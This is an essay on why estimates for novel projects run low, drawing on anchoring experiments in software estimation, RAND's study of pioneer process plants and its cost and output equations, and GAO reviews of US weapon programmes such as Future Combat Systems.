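Estimates can also drift towards a number the estimator has seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, a talk by Jørgensen (2008), describes an experiment in which software professionals estimated the hours needed for a system. Some first read that the customer thought 50 hours was reasonable, and others read 1,000 hours. The instructions said that the customer knew very little about the matter and told participants to ignore the figure. Those who saw 1,000 hours gave an average estimate of 555, those who saw 50 gave 99, and a group that saw no figure gave 456. Most claimed that the number had not influenced them at all.

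Irrelevant material can also push estimates up. In the experiments in *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (2021), people who saw requirements marked as obsolete gave higher estimates than people who saw only the current ones. The pattern appeared both among students and in an industrial setting.

It's reasonable to doubt that a firm would be so easily led when doing its normal work. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, checked by hiring 46 outsourcing companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, to estimate the same five systems. They paid about $1,500 each on average, and told the companies that they would not get the job of building anything, so nobody had a reason to bid low. The researchers gave each company, at random, either the original specification or an altered one. These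 are the median estimates for three of the alterations, from Jørgensen's talk:

| What was different | Altered version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 295 hours | 330 hours |
| Client mentions a budget worth about 100 hours | 724 hours | 956 hours |
| Client expects the system within three weeks | 142 hours | 214 hours |

All the alterations lowered the estimates, but only the short schedule had a large and statistically significant effect. Aranda (2011) reviewed the study in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* and noted that most of the effects seemed to exist but were too weak to reach significance. The low budget lowered the median estimate by about a quarter, while the 50-hour figure had lowered the average estimate in the laboratory by more than three-quarters.

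Of these results, the one on schedules matters most for large projects, where somebody often announces the date before the engineers have estimated the work. A rushed job should, if anything, take more hours. Some companies may have guessed that a client in a hurry wanted a simpler system and reasonably lowered their estimates, but nothing in the specification indicated this.

The companies' estimates also varied widely, from 17 hours to 1,160 for the system in the last row. Some of that variation must reflect differences in skill and in what each company thought the client wanted. A client who took the cheapest offer would face the same selection effect as California did with its highway contracts.

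### Breaking the work into parts

Engineers usually estimate a project by listing its tasks and adding up the time for each. The list can help by reminding people of steps they would otherwise forget. An article from Colby College describes a study suggesting that people who split "homework" into chemistry notes and a history article may predict their time more realistically.

Listing activities in more detail seems to have made estimates worse in the Norwegian experiment. The software developers made much more detailed lists than the people who dealt with customers or designed the screens, and their estimates were the lowest, averaging 665 hours. The managers who handled contracts averaged 1,487 hours. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that the developers left out activities they could not foresee, while the others compared the job with whole projects they remembered. That is a guess, since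 each role had only five people, but it fits the earlier finding that estimates for single activities were not too low on balance. The missing hours would then be in activities that were never listed.

Adding up task estimates can also give too low a total even when the list of tasks is complete. *Time Predictions*, a book by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, explains "why two plus two is usually more than four" when time estimates are added. Suppose a task takes 10 days four times out of five and 30 days otherwise. Its most likely duration is 10 days, but its average is 14. A plan that uses the most likely duration for ten such tasks, done one after another, totals 100 days, while the work takes 140 days on average.

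Breaking a task into steps probably improves predictions when people would otherwise forget steps they know about, and worsens them when people assume the list is complete. With unready technology, the list may omit steps that nobody has discovered yet.

### Small tasks, students and ordinary error

Many of these subjects were students, but the professionals did no better. In the comparison of real projects, student teams' 90% ranges contained 62% of the results, while the professionals' contained about a third. The students had been taught about overconfidence and gave ranges about twice as wide as the professionals'.

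A subtler objection is that ordinary error can look like bias. Suppose a firm's tasks take either 50 or 150 hours, equally often, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. The best estimate for each is 100 hours. An investigator who studies only the long tasks will find that the firm underestimated every one by a third, even though its estimates were unbiased. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a study in which developers underestimated large tasks and overestimated small ones. Unbiased estimates like these would produce the same pattern.

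That objection doesn't apply to Buehler and colleagues, who recorded predictions before anyone knew which tasks would run late and then counted results for the whole group. The students were 74% sure of finishing by their predicted dates, but only 37% did. This gap would not be explained by students naming the most likely date, even though that date can fall earlier than the average one.

None of these experiments involved unready technology or a board approving a billion-dollar plan. The largest job anyone estimated took a little over one person's working year, and the estimators spent a couple of hours on the estimate. A board should forecast better because it has months, consultants and records of earlier projects, but a date that someone has already promised and staff who want the plan approved should make its forecasts worse. Jørgensen and Grimstad concluded from the shrunken effects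 in their own studies that laboratory experiments can show that a bias exists, but that field studies are needed to find out how much it matters.

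## The record of first-of-a-kind industrial plants

Chemical, oil and mining companies have built enough first-of-a-kind plants for researchers to compare the results with the plans. The most detailed comparison began in 1978, when the US Department of Energy paid RAND, an American research organisation, to find out why cost estimates for new kinds of plant kept rising. The department wanted industry to make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, but too few synthetic fuel plants existed to analyse. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) therefore covers 44 commercial plants that refined oil, processed minerals or made chemicals.

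Thirty-four companies supplied the data and chose which plants to offer. RAND asked for fairly large plants in the United States or Canada, no more than 15 years old, that differed technically from earlier ones and handled liquids or solids. It also asked the companies not to pick a plant only because its cost or output had deviated from the plan. Companies supplied about 400 pieces of information on each plant, which took six months on average to assemble. RAND received material on 58 plants and dropped 14 because key records were missing.

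The sample deliberately includes more new technology than is typical of the industry, along with some standard plants for comparison. It can therefore show how results change as plants become more novel, but its average overrun isn't the industry's average. RAND promised to keep every plant's identity secret, so it published no plant-by-plant figures and outsiders can't redo the analysis.

### Estimates and final costs

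Companies estimate a plant's cost several times as the design advances. Merrow and colleagues collected 106 estimates for 40 of the plants and divided each by the final cost, so a ratio of 0.5 means the company expected to pay half of what it eventually paid. They first adjusted the figures for inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather, and decisions to build a larger plant or make a different product. The table compares the accuracy cost engineers normally expected at each stage with the actual results.

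| Estimate | Expected range (% of final cost) | Actual average (% of final cost) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | 60–140 | 49 | 7 |
| Second | 70–130 | 62 | 18 |
| Preliminary, once the company has outlined the project | 80–120 | 78 | 30 |
| Budget, with at least 30% of the engineering done | 90–110 | 83 | 27 |
| Last, with the engineering nearly finished | 95–105 | 93 | 24 |

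The engineers expected errors in both directions, but their estimates were too low on average at every stage. The preliminary estimate probably matters most, because a company that accepts it pays for a full engineering design, which can cost a tenth of the whole plant, and by then has in practice decided to build. At the average ratio between estimated and actual cost, a plant with a preliminary estimate of $100 million would cost about $128 million.

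Outside events explain only about a quarter of the shortfall in cost estimates, although people in the industry often blamed inflation, regulation and changes of scope. The average estimate was 27% below the final cost before the adjustments, and nearly three-quarters of that shortfall remained after them. Merrow and colleagues had expected new environmental and safety rules to be a major cause, but wrote that this expectation was almost completely wrong because estimators had anticipated most of the rules. The companies reported what strikes, weather and new rules had cost them and had little reason to understate those figures, so outside events probably didn't cause much more than a quarter of the shortfall.

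The result depends on what counts as a change of scope. Merrow and colleagues used the term only for changes that a company chose to make, such as building a bigger plant. If engineers discovered that the plant needed an extra unit to remove an impurity, the cost of that unit counted as an estimating error. Managers often call both "scope changes", which hides the difference between choosing to build more and finding out that the original design wouldn't work.

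The study then looked for features that predicted the ratio. The best equation starts from 1.122 and adds or subtracts the following:

| Feature | How RAND measured it | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Percentage of the estimated cost in steps never used commercially | −0.00297 per percentage point |
| Impurities | Trouble with impurities during development, from 0 to 5 | −0.02125 per point |
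| Complexity | Number of linked process steps | −0.01137 per step |
| Inclusiveness | Percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks and staff before opening | +0.00111 per percentage point |
| Project definition | From 2 (design complete, site thoroughly studied) to 8 (neither begun) | −0.04011 per point, or −0.06361 if the process is still in research |

The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio, with a typical error of 0.083. Poor project definition makes any estimate too low, and each point of poor definition has about one and a half times the effect when the process is still in research. That makes sense, because designers can't work out what treatment a site needs until they know what the process will discharge.

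Engineers can measure nearly all of these features before construction starts, so the overruns were largely predictable, at least in hindsight. Companies could have allowed for them but mostly didn't. Merrow and colleagues found no improvement in estimating over the roughly 12 years their plants covered. They suggested that many companies didn't keep or analyse the records they needed to improve, and that companies treated each failure as a special case, finding its immediate cause and concluding that it wouldn't happen again.

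Some managers knew that cost estimates for unproven technology tended to be too low. Chemical and oil companies commonly demanded an after-tax return of 25% to 40% from plants that used it, which was a crude way of allowing for the error. In a number of other cases, management made the problem worse by sending back an estimate it thought too high, and the estimators cut the contingency and replaced cautious assumptions with optimistic ones. The reduced estimates were usually even further from the final cost than the originals. RAND dropped them from the cost analysis because it considered their data too distorted to use.

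That choice leaves out some of the most direct evidence about managers. RAND collected some information on how companies ran their projects but found no relationships strong enough to use. *How Management Practices Can Affect Project Outcomes* (Myers and Devey, 1984) returned to the same database and described its analysis as exploratory because it had little management data. RAND's data are much better evidence about the plants than about what anyone believed when approving them.

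### Calculated and measured balances

Owners normally plan for a plant to produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity and leave the rest for maintenance. Merrow and colleagues averaged each plant's output over months 7 to 12 after start-up, when the usual early faults should be over. The 43 plants for which they had figures averaged 72% of design capacity. Twenty-two fell short of 85%, and nearly a quarter produced less than half of their design capacity. Owners permanently lowered the official capacity of many of these worst plants, and most of those owners reported losing money.

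The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94% of design capacity. The 34 plants with at least one averaged 66%.

The most direct test of the claim about calculations concerns the heat and mass balance. For each plant, the companies reported what percentage of the balance equations were based on data from earlier commercial plants and what percentage the designers had calculated from theory. The percentage based on earlier plants had a correlation of +0.76 with output, the strongest of the eight measures of novelty that RAND tried. A cheap new step can stop a plant as easily as an expensive one, and the share of the plant's cost in new technology had a correlation of only −0.33, compared with −0.67 for the number of new steps.

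The percentage of measured balances and the number of new steps were largely unrelated. The number of new steps alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in output, and adding the percentage of measured balances raises this to 80%. Merrow and colleagues were surprised by this and suspected that the balances reflect where in the plant the new steps are. If only the last of a plant's ten steps is new, the designers can size the other nine from experience. If only the first is new, they have to guess what comes out of it and use that guess to size everything downstream.

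A plant with measured balances is also a closer copy of an existing plant, which brings other advantages such as experienced operators. The correlation alone therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from errors in the calculations. But RAND also recorded whether a company had used the technology before, and this added nothing significant once the final equation included the balances, the new steps and two other features, so experience within the company doesn't seem to explain the result.

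The final equation for output, as a percentage of design capacity, is:

output = 85.77 − 9.69 × (new steps) + 0.33 × (% of balances measured) − 4.12 × (waste score) − 17.91 if the plant handles mainly solids

The waste score runs from 0 to 5 and records how much trouble the engineers had with waste during development. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation, with a typical error of about 9 points.

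The last term is large because plants that handled solids performed badly. The 15 solids plants averaged 49% of capacity, against 84% for the 28 that handled liquids and gases, and only two of the 15 reached 85%. In the equation, about half of that gap comes from handling solids as such. Most of the rest comes from the balance equations, since companies had measured data for only 26% of them in solids plants and 69% in the others. Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, found that the main problems were physical and mechanical, such as abrasion and moving the material, and that newer solids plants did no better than older ones. The chemistry usually worked, so a manager who had seen the reaction succeed in a laboratory would have learned little about whether the powder would block the pipes.

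A plant's size had almost no relationship with its output, whether RAND measured size by capacity (+0.09) or by cost (+0.07). The amount of engineering still to be done seems to have mattered much more in these plants. But total size isn't the same as the jump in size from the pilot plant, and even a small plant can be a very large step up from a flask.

### One plant in both equations

RAND meant companies to apply the equations to new plants, and *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how. The plant below is invented to show the arithmetic. It turns a solid feed into a chemical in five steps, three of them new. Half of its estimated cost is in new technology, its engineers rate their trouble with impurities at 4 out of 5, and the estimate covers one of the three items that RAND checked. The process is still in research, and the project definition score is 7, which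 means the company has done very little design or site work.

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.122 − (0.00297 × 50) − (0.02125 × 4) − (0.01137 × 5) + (0.00111 × 33) − (0.06361 × 7) = 0.42

The final cost is therefore about 2.4 times the estimate. Suppose also that the designers have measured data for 25% of the balances and the waste score is 3.

output = 85.77 − (9.69 × 3) + (0.33 × 25) − (4.12 × 3) − 17.91 = 35%

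If a company estimates $100 million for a plant with a capacity of 100,000 tonnes a year and plans on 90% output, it expects to spend about $1,100 per tonne of yearly production. It actually spends about $236 million and gets about 35,000 tonnes a year, or $6,800 a tonne, which is about six times the plan. If both equations are off by their typical error in the same direction, the multiple could be as low as four or as high as ten.

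Much of the cost error comes from estimating so early. If the company waited until the process had left research and the definition score had improved to 3, the ratio of estimated to actual cost would rise to 0.75, and the plant would cost about 1.3 times its estimate. But careful preparation doesn't necessarily make the plant work better. The output equation would still give 35%, because it counts only data from earlier commercial plants and the company has none for this process. Capital per unit would still be about three and a half times the plan.

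Low output is expensive because the company has to recover the cost of the plant from fewer sales. RAND calculated the oil price at which a $1.6 billion shale oil plant would earn a 15% return. In 1980 dollars, the price was less than $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85% of capacity and more than $60 if it ran at 50%. If the plant ran at 30% for its first three years and at 90% after that, the price was still more than $50.

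The equations deserve less confidence than the 83% and 90% suggest. The researchers tried many features on the same few plants and kept the ones that fitted best, which makes the fit look better than it is likely to be for new plants. Some plants supplied as many as five of the 106 cost estimates, so the estimates are not all independent. Many of the company engineers who gave the impurity and waste scores already knew how the plant had turned out, and those who knew it had failed may have remembered more trouble in development. The straight-line formula also can't be right at the extremes, since it predicts that a plant with no new steps, no waste trouble and fully measured balances would produce 119% of its capacity. Merrow and colleagues warned against treating the coefficients as exact and suggested that companies fit similar equations to their own records.

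Cost engineers still use the cost equation. Their professional association, AACE International, offers it as a working spreadsheet, according to Hollmann's *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets*.

### Overruns and the money set aside for them

Merrow's firm, Independent Project Analysis, has collected confidential data from its clients' projects since 1987. In *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects*, Merrow (2024) analysed almost 1,300 major projects with some new technology. About half only combined proven steps in a way nobody had tried commercially, which Merrow calls a new integration. Only about 4% used a substantially or entirely new process.

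Each new step raised cost growth by 3.1% on average, measured from the estimate the company used to approve the full budget. Estimators added only 0.3 percentage points of contingency for each new step. Contingency averaged 11% of the estimate for substantially new processes and 8% to 9% for the others.

These overruns are much smaller than those in the worked example, mainly because companies had done far more design work before approving the budget. The overruns also vary by industry. Each new step added 11% to the cost of oil refinery projects, but much less to the cost of chemical projects. Refiners seldom innovate unless new regulations force them to, so they lose the necessary expertise between projects.

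Each new integration also added 2.7% to the cost and half a month to the start-up, and reduced output in months 7 to 12 by 4.7% of design capacity, even though every component had already worked somewhere else. RAND had found no separate effect of new integrations on output, but its sample had only 43 plants, so a loss of about five percentage points would be hard to detect.

Lost output is the larger danger. In plants that handle liquids and gases, each new step reduced output by 2.6 percentage points. In plants fed with a uniform solid, each new step reduced it by nearly 8 points, and those with three new steps averaged 65% of planned production. Plants with three new steps and a mixed solid feed, such as ore straight from a mine, household waste or the plant matter used for cellulosic fuel, averaged less than half. Solids are also hard to test at small scale, because a small crusher may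 produce a different mix of particle sizes from a large one.

Merrow describes a company that wanted to recycle a type of plastic. The chemistry worked very well on the laboratory bench, and the company decided it didn't need a pilot plant and started on the commercial plant. But the bench tests had used a clean imitation of waste plastic, and the real waste contained cigarette ends, dirt and chewing gum. The process couldn't tolerate one of the contaminants, so the company had to stop partway through and build a pilot plant. Merrow doesn't name the company, so readers can't check the account against its records.

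New technology had no apparent effect on how late projects finished, contrary to the usual view that it causes delays. Merrow thinks this is because these projects get more people and money. Almost half of the significantly innovative ones were allowed to spend more in order to finish sooner, compared with about 30% of all projects. However, Nikolopoulos reports in *Driving Success in Innovative Technology Projects*, using the same firm's data, that start-up takes longer and is less predictable the more new steps a plant has. A project can therefore meet its construction deadline and still take a long time to get the plant working.

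### Ignorance, politics or habit

Merrow thinks contingency stays low because setting it is "extremely political", not because project teams fail to understand the risk. If so, many of the people who approve these budgets aren't overconfident, and the low figures are closer to strategic misrepresentation.

Some of the evidence suggests that incentives, and not just ignorance, keep cost estimates too low. Cost engineers know that a poorly defined project is risky, but Merrow's data show that poor definition adds much more to costs than estimators allow for. Each point of poorer definition on his firm's scale is associated with 2.6% more cost growth, but less than 0.3% more contingency. Ignorance can hardly explain that gap. Hollmann's comparison of large and small projects also suggests that incentives matter. Large process projects overran their budgets, including contingency, by a median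 of 21%, and would have needed about 31% contingency where companies usually allow 5% to 10%. The small plant projects that Hollmann describes typically finished slightly under budget. People who run small projects often keep some spare money in each budget because their superiors punish overruns, whereas an honest contingency might stop a large project from being approved.

A technical explanation also fits the figures. Estimators have often set contingency by assigning a low and a high value to each line of the estimate and simulating the total on a computer. According to Hollmann, this produces a contingency of about 9%, give or take 4 points, whatever the project's real risks. That is close to the 8% to 9% that Merrow found. An honest team could therefore trust the result without noticing that it left out the risks of the new technology.

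Merrow's own paper also contains evidence of plain misjudgement. Many project teams don't regard a new combination of process steps as innovation, so they don't look carefully at how the steps will work together. Other teams know they lack data and try to design around the gap. The team on one large project to make aviation fuel from plant and waste material skipped the pilot plant to save time. It then added a second reactor in case the first clogged and extra catalyst in case contaminants ruined some of it. The engineers were well into detailed design before they accepted that they couldn't make the heat and mass balances work, and the company paused the project indefinitely.

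All three explanations are probably true of some projects, but we can't tell from the contingency figures which applies to which. An estimator may give a low figure because they didn't know a higher one was needed, didn't dare to propose it, or trusted bad software. Only the first and last of these involve a mistake about the technology.

### Projects missing from the record

The paused fuel project illustrates a gap in both databases. An unfinished plant has no final cost or output, so it can't appear in statistics on either. Before the main study, the RAND team examined ten energy plant projects. Cost estimates rose sharply for all ten, companies built only four, and three of those ran badly. A study of finished plants would have left out the other six. Companies are more likely to cancel a project when its estimate rises, so data from finished plants probably understate how far early estimates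 fall short.

The companies' choice of plants could have biased the results in either direction. A company might have withheld an embarrassing failure, or offered one because it was interesting. Such choices could create a false link between new steps and poor output only if companies chose their innovative plants differently from their standard ones.

Independent Project Analysis also sells advice to companies on how to prepare projects, and its publications recommend better preparation. Its data are private, and even the number of projects is hard to establish. Nikolopoulos counts more than 1,500 projects with at least one new step, while only about half of the almost 1,300 in Merrow's analysis had one. Merrow counted only major projects, which may explain the difference. The government-funded RAND study found the same pattern before the firm existed. But Merrow led that study too, so the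 agreement is weaker evidence than if two unconnected teams had found the pattern.

### Poor results with proven technology

Some projects in the firm's own figures did badly even though they had no new process steps. In *Low-Carbon Projects*, Barshop reviewed 12 completed projects in areas such as biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture that companies had approved between 2017 and 2022. They used commercially proven technology and cost about $100 million on average. After adjustment for post-pandemic price rises, they overran their budgets by 31%, and they took almost 50% longer than planned. The firm's comparison group of 436 other projects from the same years, of similar complexity, had no cost growth on average and took 25% longer than planned.

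Barshop blames haste. Many of the companies were counting on grants and tax credits that had deadlines or were first come, first served. They planned to build 14% faster than the industry average and approved projects that were less well prepared than those in the comparison group. A project that normally took 30 months would be planned for 26 and finish about a year late. As the design progressed, engineers usually found more work than anyone had allowed for.

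These failures resemble those of managers who underestimate the engineering, but here the technology was ready. If a rushed, poorly defined project can fail this badly with proven equipment, rushing and poor definition may also have caused some failures blamed on unready technology. The average covers only 12 projects, though, so one or two very bad ones could account for much of it.

Calling the technology "proven" may also overstate how ready it was. Half of the projects used technology that was new to the company, which by Merrow's figures adds 8% to cost growth. Merrow also writes that new integrations are nearly universal in early renewable energy projects. On those averages, a project with unfamiliar technology and three new integrations would overrun by about 16%, roughly half the overrun of these projects. Haste and poor preparation could plausibly account for much of the rest.

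## The record of weapon programmes and other large projects

Chemical companies keep their project records private, but the US military has to report to Congress what its major weapons were expected to cost and what they cost now. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has used such records for decades to compare programmes that began with ready technology with those that did not.

### Twenty-three technologies

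GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) looked at 19 technologies from five weapon programmes and four from the companies Ford and Hughes. GAO asked the people who managed them how ready each one had been when it went into a product's design, and the answers ran from level 2 to level 9. Four of the products had gone far enough to show results:

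| Product | Readiness levels of its new technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The submunition was a small weapon that used sound and infrared sensors to find tanks. The Army began developing it when its acoustic sensor had only reached technology readiness level 2, at which a possible use exists only on paper. Its key technologies had not gone through the Army's research organisations, so the programme manager took them on knowing little about how ready they were. GAO considered these technologies a main cause of the overrun. It was more cautious about blaming technology for the Comanche's overrun, because the Army had also changed that programme's scope, funding and pace.

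The Navy handled a new periscope differently. The periscope used sensors on a mast, connected by cable, instead of a long tube running down through the submarine. The Navy tested it at sea on an existing submarine in 1992 and 1993, and didn't make it a requirement for the new Virginia class until 1995. When a new system for ejecting weapons from Virginia-class submarines didn't mature as expected, the Navy used an existing one.

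The GAO study is a weak test. GAO picked companies known for success, but a mix of weapon programmes with and without problems. The managers already knew how the projects had turned out when they rated the technologies. The 23 technologies came from only a few products, and one troubled helicopter accounted for five of the unready ones. The companies also started counting later than the military, because most of them launched a product only when its technology had reached level 8, while the military launched programmes with much of the development still to do.

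In 1999 the Marines' new amphibious vehicle, one of the study's good examples, was within 15% of its planned cost and schedule, and GAO praised the way its managers had matured the technology. Renamed the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, it later proved unreliable in pre-production tests, even though its technology was mature and its design stable by GAO's standards. By 2007 its estimated cost had risen from $8.4 billion to $11.3 billion for the same number of vehicles.

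### Mature and immature starts

GAO began annual assessments of major weapon programmes in 2003. The most quoted comparison comes from its *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), which covered 52 programmes. It found that research and development costs had grown by 34.9% in programmes that began with immature technology and by 4.8% in the others. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reported growth of 32.3% and 2.6%.

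These are averages weighted by cost, so expensive programmes count for more. If a $10 billion programme grows by 10% and a $1 billion programme doubles, the simple average is 55% but the weighted average is 18%. GAO put some of the simple averages in its footnotes, and they change the picture:

| Growth since the first full estimate | 2006, mature start | 2006, immature start | 2007, mature start | 2007, immature start |
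|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development cost, weighted | 4.8% | 34.9% | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Research and development cost, simple average | not given | not given | 7% | 56% |
| Total cost per unit bought, weighted | under 1% | nearly 27% | under 1% | 30% |
| Total cost per unit bought, simple average | 2.8% | 19.8% | 21% | 31% |

The gap in development cost remains either way. The gap in the cost of each aircraft, ship or missile is much less certain, because in 2007 the typical programme that started with mature technology had also become about a fifth more expensive per unit. Unit cost depends on how many units the military buys as well as on how development goes. The Air Force first planned to buy five Space Based Infrared System High missile-warning satellites at about $816 million each, but by 2006 it expected to buy three at about $3.4 billion each. Technology that matured late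 raised the total cost, which was then spread over fewer satellites.

Schedules followed the same pattern as development costs. In 2007, programmes that had started with mature technology were less than a month late on average, and the others were more than 20 months late.

Few programmes had a mature start, however. Only 10% did in the 2006 assessment, and 16% in 2007. The 10% is about five programmes, and the cost comparison may have included even fewer because GAO had complete records for only 26. One unusual programme can greatly change an average over so few.

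The department objected that its own policy required only level 6, one step below GAO's standard. GAO redid the 2006 comparison using level 6. Costs grew by 18.8% in programmes that met that standard and by 34.6% in those that did not.

Oddly, programmes that had reached level 6 but not level 7 did no better than those that started with much less mature technology. All the programmes below level 7 together grew by 34.9%, and the ones below level 6 grew by 34.6%, so those at level 6 must have grown by about 35% or more. Perhaps most problems appear in the last step, from a realistic test to real operating conditions. Or perhaps the few programmes that started at level 7 were easier in other ways, for instance because they upgraded an existing weapon.

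In GAO's records, costs rose by 28.3% in total among 29 programmes that had finished development. Of this, 8.5 percentage points came before the critical design review, the check about halfway through development when the detailed design should be settled, and 19.7 came after it. This would happen if unknowns surface when people start building and testing. It would also happen if managers knew about the problems earlier and put off reporting them, which GAO thought their incentives encouraged.

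### Who decides that a technology is mature

GAO scored each programme from a questionnaire that the programme office filled in. The office itself listed the critical technologies, meaning the new ones that the weapon depended on, and rated each on the nine-level scale. GAO asked for clarification where it had reason to doubt an answer, but in most cases it did not check the list or the ratings. For older programmes, it was not always possible to reconstruct how ready the technology had been at the start.

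Honest people can rate the maturity of the same hardware differently. In 2006 the office in charge of the Airborne Laser, a missile-destroying laser carried by a Boeing 747, rated its method of managing the high-power beam as fully mature. By 2007 it had lowered the rating because nobody had demonstrated the method in realistic conditions. That same year, officials considered all three critical technologies of a naval missile interceptor mature, but GAO thought two were not. Some of their operating modes had yet to succeed in flight, and one had failed in a 2003 test.

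Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* reports that the companies developing a new short-range air defence missile for the Army rated some of its technologies as more mature than the Army's programme office did. Officials were not certain why, but suggested that the companies interpreted the readiness levels less strictly.

A programme can also avoid a low rating by not naming any critical technologies. GAO found in 2026 that eleven programmes which had joined the military's fast track since 2018 named none at the start. The Army identified the critical technologies of its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle seven years after putting it on the fast track, and several turned out to be immature.

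Random errors in the ratings would make the gap between mature and immature programmes look smaller than it is, by putting some programmes in the wrong group. Ratings made with hindsight would make it look larger, because an official whose programme has overrun is more likely to remember the technology as immature. The engineers who scored RAND's chemical plants may have done the same.

### The fast track in 2026

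The military's fast track, called the middle tier of acquisition, is for weapons that it can prototype or field within five years. Yet between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology, including some at technology readiness level 3 or 4. Seven of eight programmes now on it still have immature technology. Nine that entered with several immature technologies have made limited progress on them.

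The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile programme, for example, will move off the fast track at least a year later than planned. The Air Force has cut the number of flight tests from seven to five, and according to Breaking Defense, officials warned that a significant failure would probably leave no time to finish them within the programme's five-year schedule.

GAO contrasts these programmes with the F-15EX fighter. Its critical technologies were at level 7 or above when it joined the fast track, and it reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s, which made its technology mature and the whole job easier. The comparison therefore can't show how much mature technology alone would have helped a hypersonic missile.

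Major programmes outside the fast track take longer, now averaging just over 12 years from their start to a first usable capability. The 43 that have reached that point took about 11 years, and 17 that have not reached it are expected to take more than 12. GAO expects the average to rise, because several programmes have delayed tests and reviews without moving their final dates.

Unready technology is only part of the reason weapon programmes run into trouble. The Navy's latest destroyers are 55 months behind schedule because of trouble hiring workers, supply shortages and frequent design changes. The Navy cut its new Constellation class of frigates from 20 ships to two after years of design instability. The B-52 bomber's new engines are a commercial type, yet the Air Force now expects the programme to take 14 years from its start to its first capability. GAO has recommended that fast-track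 programmes begin only with mature technology, and the department has agreed.

### The Army's Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems, the largest acquisition programme the Army had ever planned, shows how these problems can add up. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with new armoured vehicles, drones, robots, sensors and munitions, all connected by one wireless network. The new brigades had to be as deadly and as hard to destroy as existing ones, but much lighter. The plan was for information to replace heavy armour, since a crew that saw the enemy first could shoot first or move away.

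That idea made the vehicles' weight depend on a network that did not exist. The Army also wanted to fly the vehicles in the C-130, a medium-sized transport aircraft, so each one had to weigh under 20 tons when ready for combat. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the programme ended, found that these were the only requirements designers could not trade away. Experts had warned that the weight limit was too close to the C-130's maximum load. As with the single-stage rocket, this left little room for any weight added later.

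The programme moved quickly to approval. In 2001 the Army halved the time for working out its concepts and requirements, and in 2003 it began development and hired Boeing to help define and run the programme. It planned to finish development in about five and a half years, faster than usual for a single weapon. According to RAND, most requirements had not been technically analysed when development began.

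Francis (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told the Senate on behalf of GAO that only 40% of the critical technologies were nearing maturity in 2003, and that Army officials believed they could mature the rest in three years. In March 2006, GAO reported that none of the 49 critical technologies had reached the level that department policy recommended for starting a programme. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they use different thresholds, but by either threshold the programme had started early. In 2008, GAO found that eight technologies had made no progress in five years or had received lower ratings than at the start, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2008).

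The vehicles grew from 19 tons to 29. The Army gave up on carrying them in the C-130 and planned to fly three at a time in the much larger C-17. The software estimate rose from 33 million lines of code to 114 million. Two separate programmes were supposed to supply the network's radios and communications, and both ran late. The Army lengthened the development schedule to ten years.

By 2007 the estimated cost of the 15 brigades had risen from $85.5 billion to $131.7 billion. Some of that increase was for systems the Army added in 2004, so underestimated difficulty doesn't explain all of it.

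By 2009 the Army had used about 60% of its development money and time but had only reached the preliminary design review. The more expensive work of detailed design, building and testing was still to come. The schedule also overlapped development with production, so Congress would have had to approve money for the first production run in February 2011, before the Army had shown that the network worked. The Department of Defense cancelled the programme in June 2009, after spending an estimated $18 billion, according to DefenceTalk.

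Much of this, such as the expectation that most of the technology would mature in three years, matches the claim that managers mistake feasibility for near-readiness. But RAND reports that the Army knew its weight limit was extreme and intended the C-130 rule partly to force designers to keep the vehicles light, not as a realistic requirement. RAND also found that the Army sometimes liberally interpreted expert assessments that cast doubt on its core requirements. People in the programme had the warnings, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

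The cancellation had other causes too. The Secretary of Defense wanted equipment for nearer-term needs as well as lower risk, at a time when the Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. RAND criticised the programme for planning mainly around major wars between states and for underestimating how different the intelligence needs of other conflicts would be, so even a network that worked might have been the wrong thing to buy. Francis thought the programme had useful features, including its plan to design one network instead of connecting separate systems afterwards, but thought it was too ambitious to invent the network and design the vehicles that relied on it at the same time.

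### Six programmes that overran and four that did not

Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015) examined six Air Force programmes in another RAND study, *Extreme Cost Growth*, choosing them because their costs had risen enormously. They judged that none had been ready when the Air Force approved full development. Five had immature technology that was hard to integrate.

Many of the six programmes had promised savings from new methods, such as adapting commercial technology instead of developing military versions. Their managers underestimated how hard it would be to adapt the technology. More realistic independent estimates were available when the Air Force approved the programmes, but many of the programmes adopted optimistic ones. Lorell and colleagues advise planners to start from what earlier weapons of the same kind cost, and to be sceptical of claims that a new method or technology will make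 the next one much cheaper.

Managers can easily escape the outside view, which bases a forecast on the record of similar projects, by claiming to have a new method. A manager can accept that past satellites overran but argue that this one will be built differently. That is sometimes true, but the expected savings are themselves a forecast, usually without a track record. A budget that includes them relies on unready management methods as well as unready technology.

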